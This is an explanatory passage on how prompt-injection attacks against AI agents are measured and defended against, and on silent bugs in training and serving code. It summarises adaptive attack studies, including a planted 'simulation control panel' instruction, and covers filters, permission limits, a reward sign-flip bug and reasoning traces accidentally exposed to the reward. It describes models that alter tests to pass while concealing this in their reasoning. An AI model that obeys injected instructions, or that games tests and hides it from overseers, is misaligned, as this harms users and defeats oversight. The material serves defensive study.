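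In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the target or its defence behaves. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" to mean either that the attacker knows how the defence works or that the attacker learns from repeated attempts. A test report should state which of these abilities the attacker had.

Researchers had already seen this problem in image recognition. Ma and colleagues recount that many defences against adversarial examples did well against fixed attacks but failed once somebody adapted the attack to them. In 2020, another team broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, so developers' own adaptive tests can be too weak.

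Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did something similar for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacking twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, according to Narisetty and colleagues, and human attackers reached 100%. These attackers had large resources and full knowledge of the defences, and people often helped to generate the attacks. The figures therefore show how badly the defences can fail, but they do not predict how often an outsider who sends a single malicious email would succeed.

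In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on a larger set of tasks. They collected injections, most of them planted on live websites, from pages that a commercial browser agent had read, and tried them on seven AI models in 1,024 tasks. The unchanged injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When an injection failed, one AI model reviewed what the agent had done and others rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. With these rewrites, the attacks succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41% of tasks.

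The unchanged injections were also a poor guide to which models were safer. Their success rate was lowest against GPT-5.5, at 0.49%, compared with 0.59% against both Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5. Once the attacker adapted the injections, it succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and 95.41% against Kimi K2. A buyer who relied on the unchanged injections would have preferred GPT-5.5 to Sonnet 5 and seen almost no difference between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.

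Some of the increase may have come from extra tries rather than better wording, since the adaptive attacker had 64 tries and the original injection had one. Success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, but those that had to change something in the application succeeded on 7.90%. The lower figure is the relevant one for an organisation worried about deleted files.

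### What published success rates count

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

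Even the 0.5% is not very reassuring, because participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate also depends on whether the denominator is attempts or submissions. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 68,000 of their attempts. The same successful attacks made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

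The participants knew more than a stranger would, because they could see the conversation up to the point where their text went in and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of how often real attacks succeed.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study that used AI agents as attackers. The study had 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools for a user and finds planted text in the last tool's output. In one, the model books a tutoring session, and the attackers' goal is to make it record a blood pressure reading. Sixteen attacking agents, in eight teams of two, worked on each scenario. They shared notes and could see which attempts had come closest. Each agent could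 test 20 injections, for a total of 320 per scenario. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the target withstood the first 150 tries in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested. Three models with publicly available weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood all 320 tries in only 1% of scenarios. Against weaker Gemini models, Argon withstood 150 tries in every scenario. A good result can therefore go out of date when a better attacker appears, even if the system hasn't changed.

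| Test | What counts as one case | Attacker | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A task, broken at least once | AI models, up to 64 tries per task | 30.66–95.41% of tasks |
| Dziemian and colleagues | A single attempt | 464 people, free to choose their targets | 0.5–8.5% of attempts |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | A scenario, broken at least once | 16 AI agents sharing up to 320 tries | 13% of scenarios after 150 tries, 34% after 320 |

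The table's figures for Gemini 4 Argon (34%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) measure different things, so they don't show that Argon is easier to attack. The 34% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded after hundreds of tries, while the 8.5% is the share of single attempts that succeeded. The attacks also had different goals. Kurakin and colleagues asked for harmless actions, so that a model could not pass merely by recognising that an action was dangerous, and they switched off Google's protections outside the model. When testers reuse successful attacks from the Gray Swan competition, less than 1% of them succeed against recent Gemini models.

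Even results for one model in one study can differ widely. At the full budget, the Argon attackers broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of 100 scenarios. In a separate experiment, Kurakin and colleagues attacked the same model in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with Google's other protections switched on. They used a different attacking model and only 25 tries, and succeeded in 6 scenarios.

### The arithmetic of repetition

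An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a low rate per attempt can add up to a high risk. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition. One attempt then fails with a probability of 0.995. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. But real attempts are not independent, partly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Imagine that an attempt has a 1% chance in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is still 0.5%. After 200 attempts on each scenario, the attacker can expect to have broken 87% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, which is 43% overall. Further attempts would never get past 50%.

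Attackers also learn from one another and from their own successes. In the Gray Swan competition, one participant succeeded with 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Once somebody has found an attack like this, the next attempt is much more likely to succeed than the average attempt. In an office, the same email could work on hundreds of employees' assistants at once.

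Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an automated attacker that targeted Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. It succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The simple formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, so it was close for ten but greatly overstated the risk for a hundred. Testers should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

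A system may still be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. If an attack works 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 100 independent attempts will all fail. After 100 failed attempts, a tester can therefore rule out success rates well above 3%, but not a rate of 1%, which would matter to a company that receives thousands of emails a day.

### Adversarial training

Developers can try to lower the success rate of attacks through adversarial training, in which they add attacks to the training examples and adjust the weights until the model responds to them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their digit-recognition network in 2014, and its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the same one-step method produced the altered images for both training and testing, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would handle other attacks.

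Training an agent against prompt injection is harder than training a chatbot against jailbreaks. The chatbot only has to refuse, but the agent has to ignore an instruction that a stranger put in an email and still use the rest of the email to finish the task a worker gave it.

Developers need many attacks, and they often use reinforcement learning to train another model to write them. He et al. tested whether more successful attacks make better training material, using two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran both against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. Against Qwen, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

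He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy correct actions recorded earlier. In reinforcement learning, it chose its own actions and received a reward only if it finished the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. The researchers tested the trained models on 40 other tasks with three attacks not used in training. The table shows how many tasks the most effective of these attacks succeeded on.

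| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only one of the differences is large. The others are one or two tasks. For Llama, the collections were almost the same size, with 1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer. A larger collection therefore does not guarantee a better defence, but four setups are too few to show that it usually makes the defence worse. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already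 worked on them against an unprotected Qwen model. The rates are therefore higher than they would be for randomly chosen tasks.

He and colleagues suspect that the generators found a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and kept rewording them. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into strategies. They then measured how well those strategies accounted for attacks from a different source. The scores for both generators stopped improving early, even as the collections grew. This supports the explanation, although the scores depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as the same strategy. Buyers therefore have reason to ask a vendor how many different kinds of attack it used, as well as how many attacks.

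Adversarial training also made the models less useful. Qwen's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 62% to between 49% and 61%, and Llama's fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%. This is probably because the models learned to stop work whenever a document contained something that looked like a command. PIPETTE, the method developed by He and colleagues, rewards the attack generator for finding new strategies and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Zorz reports that Qwen then completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training. Attackers with about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

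### Certified robustness

Adversarial training does not show whether an untried attack would work. Certified robustness methods prove that no attack in a limited set can change the model's output for a particular input.

The spam filter from the previous section, with its 1,000 weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and its threshold of zero, gives a simple example. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the score can rise by at most

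1,000 × 0.1 × ε = 100ε

The harmless message had a score of −0.4. As long as ε is below 0.004, no combination of changes, tried or untried, can get it blocked. The attack worked at ε = 0.01, so no certificate can cover a value that large.

Neural networks are too complicated for such a short calculation. One widely used method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and lets the network's answers vote. A small change to the input can shift the vote only by a limited amount. If a share p of all noisy copies would get the winning label, the vote cannot change for any alteration smaller than

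R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, and a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives R = 0.64. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 1,000 features by 0.01 each gives a size of about 0.32, which this certificate would cover. Developers can raise σ to cover larger alterations, but more noise makes the input harder to recognise. They also have to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated high probability.

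A certificate guarantees only that the system's label for one particular input will stay the same if the input is altered by less than R. That label may have been wrong to begin with. A wig or a sticker on a road sign can easily exceed R. The guarantee is even less useful to the office worker, because the stranger adds whole sentences of his choice to an email and need not keep the change small. Anyone who receives a certificate should compare the changes it covers with those the attacker in the threat model can make.

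### Filters

A filter examines material before the agent acts on it and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injection. It can be a small model trained for the purpose or a general language model instructed to look for attacks. Testers should measure how many attacks it misses and how much harmless material it blocks.

Chen and colleagues tested filters on pairs of web pages that were identical except that one contained an injection. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models by their combined measure, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on such pairs did better than either. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML, the code behind a web page, and 7.40% of the same pages converted to a simpler text format.

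Even a false-alarm rate of 1.35% can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 pages and one in 1,000 contains an injection. Judging by its test results, the small filter would catch about 98 of the 100 injections but also flag about 1,350 harmless pages. A filter with GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate for HTML would flag about 14,300 harmless pages. Employees who see that many false warnings will soon stop reading them.

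Adaptive attacks weaken filters further. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, including four filters, and let an AI model revise each injection six times. The attacker could see whether an injection had worked but not which defence it faced. On GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard had stopped all the fixed attacks, but the revised ones succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard, because it removed text they needed.

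PIGuard did worst when the user let outside material determine what the agent should do. Revised attacks succeeded in 54.2% of those cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. If the worker asks her assistant to do whatever is on a shared to-do list, the attacker can add an item to the list. That item does not need to look like a command to an AI, so the filter has little to detect.

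A model that can spot an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, it had recognised that injection as an attack in the classification task. This is a reason to run detection as a separate step and not to accept a good detection score as evidence that an agent is safe.

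### Limits on what an agent may do

The remaining approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a stranger and to limit the damage it can do. Ordinary software outside the model checks every tool request against a set of rules before carrying it out. If the office worker asks for a summary of her mail, the rules might allow the assistant to read messages and nothing else. If a planted sentence then leads the model to ask to delete "drafts", the software refuses however the sentence is worded, because it never reads the sentence.

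Systems differ in where their rules come from and what they check. Progent checks the name and details of each tool request against rules that a language model writes for the task. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can stop an agent from sending a payment to an account number that appeared only in a stranger's email.

Two tests in 2026 suggest that such limits withstand adaptive attacks better than filters do. In the test by Ma and colleagues, revised attacks succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini. Revising the attacks raised the success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. The limits also held when users left the choice of action open, which is when the filters did worst.

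The attacker in that test had only six revisions and did not know the rules. A determined attacker would study Progent, whose code is public, before choosing a method. Some of the researchers had also developed ROPE, one of the four systems of this kind tested, although the other three gave similar results.

Narisetty and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the defence but tested only Progent. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. Standard injections succeeded in 25.8% of cases on average without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack aimed at the language model that writes Progent's rules. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that had already been approved, and it succeeded in only 2.6% of cases.

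That figure may depend as much on the attack as on Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one such attack, did not use automated methods to improve it, and present the result as preliminary. Their work has not been peer reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, is developing security tools based on the same approach.

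They say an attack would be especially hard to stop if it used only actions that the user's task already permits. The office worker asked her assistant to delete something, so the rules must allow deletion, and they would protect the current report only if they limited deletion to the folder "old drafts". Rules about actions also can't prevent harm in the text itself, such as a false statement that a planted instruction makes the assistant add to a summary.

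These defences also make agents less useful. DRIFT lowered the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points in the same test. CaMeL reduced completion the most of all ten defences on four of the five models. In the LaunchSafe test, with injections present, Progent lowered the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls.

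Much of the difficulty comes from tasks that require the system to act on a stranger's text, such as adding a meeting proposed in an email to a calendar. Some systems ask the user to approve such actions. An attacker can then try to deceive the user instead, and someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may approve a harmful one without reading it.

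## How programming errors appear in learned systems

An assistant that resists every attack can still delete the wrong folder because of a bug in its own code. When the office worker's file tool split the name "old drafts" in two, the command log showed the error. Bugs in the code that trains or runs a model are usually harder to trace, because the program often finishes without an error message and the only symptom is that the model doesn't behave as its developers intended.

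### Why faulty code can still produce a working model

A conventional program crashes when it reaches an operation it can't carry out, such as opening a file that doesn't exist. Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, which a computer can do even when the numbers are wrong. The optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, has no information about what the developers wanted. It reduces whatever error the code calculates on whatever examples the code supplies.

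Suppose a developer trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails, of which 1,000 are spam. The emails are in one file and the labels, "spam" or "harmless", are in another. By mistake, the loading code skips the first email as if it were a heading, so each remaining email gets the label of the one before it. Python's usual function for pairing two lists ignores the label left over at the end, so the program doesn't crash. If the emails are in random order, the labels are now unrelated to the text. The filter can do no better than treat all emails alike, and because 90% of the labels are "harmless", it learns to let everything through. It will then be right about 90% of the time, even in a test with correct labels. A developer who had hoped for 95% might decide that the filter needs more data and not look for a bug.

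Training can also hide a mistake by compensating for it. If the training code accidentally halves one of the filter's inputs, the optimiser can double the matching weight, and the filter works as well as it would have without the mistake. Another programmer may then write the code that runs the finished filter and not halve that input. The input is now twice as large as it was in training, so the filter can make errors even though the new code is correct.

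A silent bug is a programming error that produces wrong behaviour without a crash or error message. Developers rarely know how well a correct version of their program would perform, so they cannot tell from a disappointing result whether they have a bug or just a hard problem.

### Catalogues of real faults

Several research teams have collected faults from real projects. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier collection by Zhang and colleagues of 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The bugs came from 11 projects on GitHub, where programmers share code, and from Stack Overflow, where they ask each other for help. Zhang and colleagues identified seven kinds of root cause, such as unsuitable model settings and misuse of the library, and four kinds of symptom.

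Humbatova and colleagues covered two more libraries, Keras and PyTorch, and read 1,059 items: 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 271 GitHub issues and proposed changes, and 311 records of changes to code. Only 149 of these concerned faults specific to deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Interviews with 20 researchers and developers added 226 more. The resulting 375 faults were of 92 kinds. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, at least half had experienced each of 13 categories of fault, out of the 15 they were asked about.

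Wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once online, and too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online. Arrays with the wrong dimensions were more common online, with 21 cases compared with 5 in the interviews. Humbatova and colleagues explain that posting a question or opening an issue seldom solves a training problem. A catalogue based only on public reports would therefore miss many faults that lower a model's quality.

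Their catalogue includes choices that merely turned out badly, such as using too many layers, so it is not a count of coding mistakes. It also leaves out ordinary programming errors. When the team checked a random sample of 100 candidate items from GitHub, 97 had nothing to do with how the project used its deep-learning library, and the team then filtered such items out. The catalogue would have excluded the mistake with the spaces in "old drafts" too. AI systems are likely to have plenty of ordinary bugs as well as the specialised ones.

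In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues looked for silent bugs inside a library rather than in the programs that use it. They started with 1,168 closed bug reports about the Keras part of TensorFlow. Three reviewers, working independently, agreed on 77 bugs that the library's developers had acknowledged and fixed, that somebody could reproduce, and that did not stop the program.

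| Effect on the user's program | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | The reported average error is wrong if the last batch of examples is smaller than the others |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | Setting the learning rate to zero does not stop the weights from changing |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | A progress bar fills the screen with "=" signs |
| Wrong saving or reloading | 10 | A model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% after the user saves and reloads it |
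| Wrong resulting shape | 6 | The library reports the wrong dimensions for a layer's output |
| Slower running or higher memory use | 4 | Repeated evaluations take up more and more memory |
| Wrong structure | 3 | The library adds a duplicate layer to the model |

Some of these bugs are only a nuisance, but 13 of the 23 wrong calculations were in the most serious of four levels, meaning they completely changed the model's results. The 77 bugs are about 7% of the reports, but this is not a reliable measure of how common silent bugs are, because somebody had to notice each one before it could enter the collection. Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 103 users of the library, and 72.8% considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs that cause a crash or an error message. The researchers had emailed more than 4,000 people, so those who responded may have been unusually interested in the subject.

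Large language models need software that divides the work among many processors. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, studied 308 fixed bugs in three such packages: 168 in Microsoft's DeepSpeed, 131 in HPC-AI Tech's Colossal-AI and 9 in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. The three most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect output and failure to install or compile. Programming errors in learned systems are therefore not always silent. But users are much more likely to report a crash than a silent bug, so these figures probably understate the share of silent bugs.

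Yu and colleagues found that almost every kind of root cause could lead to a crash, incorrect output, a failed build or poor performance, so the symptom alone is a poor guide to the cause. The fixes were often small, with 48% taking ten lines of code or fewer.

### Typical faults from data to deployment

Faults can enter at every stage of building a system, starting with the data. The most frequent fault in the catalogue by Humbatova and colleagues, recorded 33 times, was a missing step in preparing the training data, such as converting all inputs to the same scale. One developer described loading images with their colour values in the wrong order, and could not explain why the program ran at all. Yu and colleagues report that a faulty loading program in Colossal-AI supplied the same prompts repeatedly. A model trained on them would have seen far less variety than its developers intended,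 even with the correct number of training steps.

In the next stage, defining the model's structure, a developer may leave out a layer, choose the wrong type or connect two layers whose dimensions don't match. A mismatch often stops the program, but a missing or unsuitable layer may only make the model less accurate. The optimiser can still train the flawed model, so the developer gets no error message.

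The code for the loss or reward may calculate something other than the formula the programmer intended. This can be the most damaging kind of fault, because all of the training then optimises the wrong target. If the code correctly calculates a reward that the designer chose badly, the problem is different and closer to a misread instruction.

The training loop is the code that repeatedly measures the model's error and adjusts its weights. One of its settings, the learning rate, controls the size of each adjustment. In one of the Keras bugs that Tambon and colleagues describe, a user changed the learning rate to zero, which should have frozen the weights. The change had no effect, and the weight in the user's example fell from about 0.90 to about 0.005 over the following steps. In a DeepSpeed bug, the program updated the learning rate after adjusting the weights instead of before, so the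 adjustment still used the default value.

Faults in numerical libraries affect people who made no mistake of their own. One Keras bug gave the wrong average error when batches differed in size. If two examples in one batch have an average error of 10 and the only example in the next batch has an error of 9, the correct average is (10 + 10 + 9) ÷ 3 ≈ 9.67. Keras reported 9.5 because it averaged the two batch averages. Training was unaffected, because the bug was only in the number shown to the user. With the saving and reloading bug, the reloaded model could perform badly even though a user who checked its accuracy before saving would have seen a perfect score.

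Users of a faulty library tend to suspect their own code first. The symptom may also point to the wrong part of the library. For example, some DeepSpeed users saw warnings from a feature they had switched off. Processors were sending each other numbers in one 16-bit format but treating them as another, which produced infinite values and triggered the warnings.

A bug in serving, the stage at which a finished model answers requests, can change the answers without changing the weights. Yu and colleagues describe a bug in DeepSpeed that gave different results for identical inputs, even when the user had fixed the random seed, the starting number that should make results repeatable. Developers changed 1,155 lines of code to fix it.

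None of the four catalogues covers the code around an agent, such as the office worker's file tool. Mistakes in that code can give the model false information. If a tool cuts off long documents without a warning, the assistant may summarise the first ten pages as though they were the whole document. If a tool reports success after a failed backup, the assistant may delete the originals. A similar mistake occurred in Colossal-AI, where the control program kept displaying "running normally" after one computer had failed. A person might check such a message against other signs of trouble, but an agent may have no other source of information.

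### The sign error in OpenAI's preference experiment

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" style. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explain the method. People saw four continuations of a passage and chose the best. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

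R = r − β · log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training would write it, and ρ is the probability that the original model would have written it. If training makes a continuation much more likely, the logarithm is large and R falls. β sets how much R falls. The average of the logarithm over the model's own outputs is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so researchers call the second term the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues needed the penalty because the people judged only style. Without it, the model could have produced incoherent text that happened to score highly.

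While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that this would normally have produced incoherent text. Reversing the whole of R gives

−r + β · log(π / ρ)

which favours badly rated text but also favours text that the original model would almost never have written. Anybody who looked at the output would have seen gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. OpenAI does not show the faulty code, but the fluent output implies that this second reversal cancelled the first for the penalty and left

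−r − β · log(π / ρ)

Training therefore still kept the model close to normal English while pushing it toward the lowest possible score. In Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of training with the correct signs, the probability of each text is proportional to ρ · e^(r/β). Reversing the sign of r makes it proportional to ρ · e^(−r/β). The following table uses invented numbers and β = 0.5.

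| Continuation | ρ | r | ρ · e^(r/β), correct | ρ · e^(−r/β), with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | 0.001 | −4 | 0.0000003 | 3.0 |
| Random characters | 10⁻³⁰ | −1.5 | 5 × 10⁻³² | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |

With the correct signs, the cheerful sentence is by far the most likely, but the bug makes the explicit sentence about 100 times as likely as the cheerful one. The random characters remain practically impossible either way because the original model gave them almost no probability.

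The explicit sentence in the table reflects what happened. OpenAI had told the people rating the texts to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon produced nothing else. OpenAI describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Training could push the model towards offensive text only because the reward model recognised it reliably, so the parts of the system that worked well made the damage worse.

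The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that the people rating the texts could have halted the run if they'd had something like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

### Anthropic's three serving bugs

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate bugs that overlapped in time. All three were in the software and settings that Anthropic used to run the models, which it had not retrained.

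The longest-lasting bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once, and from 5 August some short requests went to servers set up for that version. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed work among servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

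The share of users who noticed a problem could be much higher than the share of requests affected. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the original request, so one user could get a series of poor answers while a colleague saw nothing unusual.

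A separate mistake, in the settings of servers that used Google's TPU chips, corrupted the text. From 25 August, the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors. The mistake affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the settings change.

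The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for the chips. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks at random from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most likely token was sometimes missing from this group. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others more precise 32-bit numbers. At the lower precision, probabilities such as 0.3012 and 0.3008 become equal, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

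In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the difference in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The errors could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran just before or after, or on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The company eventually switched to a slightly slower but exact method.

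Anthropic corrected the routing code on 4 September, a month after the problem began, and finished installing the correction everywhere on 18 September. Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow detection. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Each bug had different symptoms and affected different services at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change.

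The company's regular tests also failed to show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The drop in the average score may also have been too small to detect. As a rough calculation, if a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by only 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with a typical score of 80%, chance alone moves the result by about 1.3 points. Even the worst hour would have lowered the score by only 3.2 points, and only if the test questions had passed through the same routing software as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

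### Reasoning traces exposed to the reward

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. It is most useful for this if training does not reward the model for how the reasoning looks.

Suppose a model in training has to fix a faulty program so that it passes a test. The model writes in its reasoning that it can't find the fault and will alter the test instead, and then does so. If the program that calculates the reward checks only the altered files, it may fail to detect this and give a high score. If it also checks the reasoning, it may give a low score because of the admission. Training can then increase the reward by teaching the model either to stop altering tests or to keep altering them without mentioning it. In the second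 case, the bad behaviour continues and the developers lose the warning that the reasoning gave them.

Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that this kind of exposure had happened by accident, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. A technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage from Anthropic quoted by a commenter on the essay, the problem was limited to three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks.

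Redwood Research's main objection is that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning before. A different error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after discovering that error. Before that, the company had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as AI systems do more of the development work and people check less of it. It also says that safety assessments will be unreliable if developers can't be sure that training followed their plan.

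Redwood also thinks that the larger error was easy to find. It suggests that somebody could have inspected 100 random examples of what the reward function received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of picking 100 sound ones would be

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and that a process to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of weeks. It admits that it is speculating about how Anthropic works internally. The inspector would also have needed to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there.

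The 8% figure doesn't show how much harm the exposure did, because that depends on how each reward function used the text it received. One reader objected that in office or computer tasks the reward depends on whether the model finished the job, so the reasoning would not have affected the score. Another replied that a reward model may also judge the model's general conduct, and would then penalise a stated intention to cheat. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would ignore the reasoning, while a language model asked to grade the whole episode would probably take it into account.

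Redwood qualifies its criticism, noting that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on reasoning traces and that these errors are not representative of the company's overall safety work. It also guesses that accidental exposure is not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Claude models sometimes reason in their visible answers, which training does reward, and habits learned there may carry over to the hidden reasoning.

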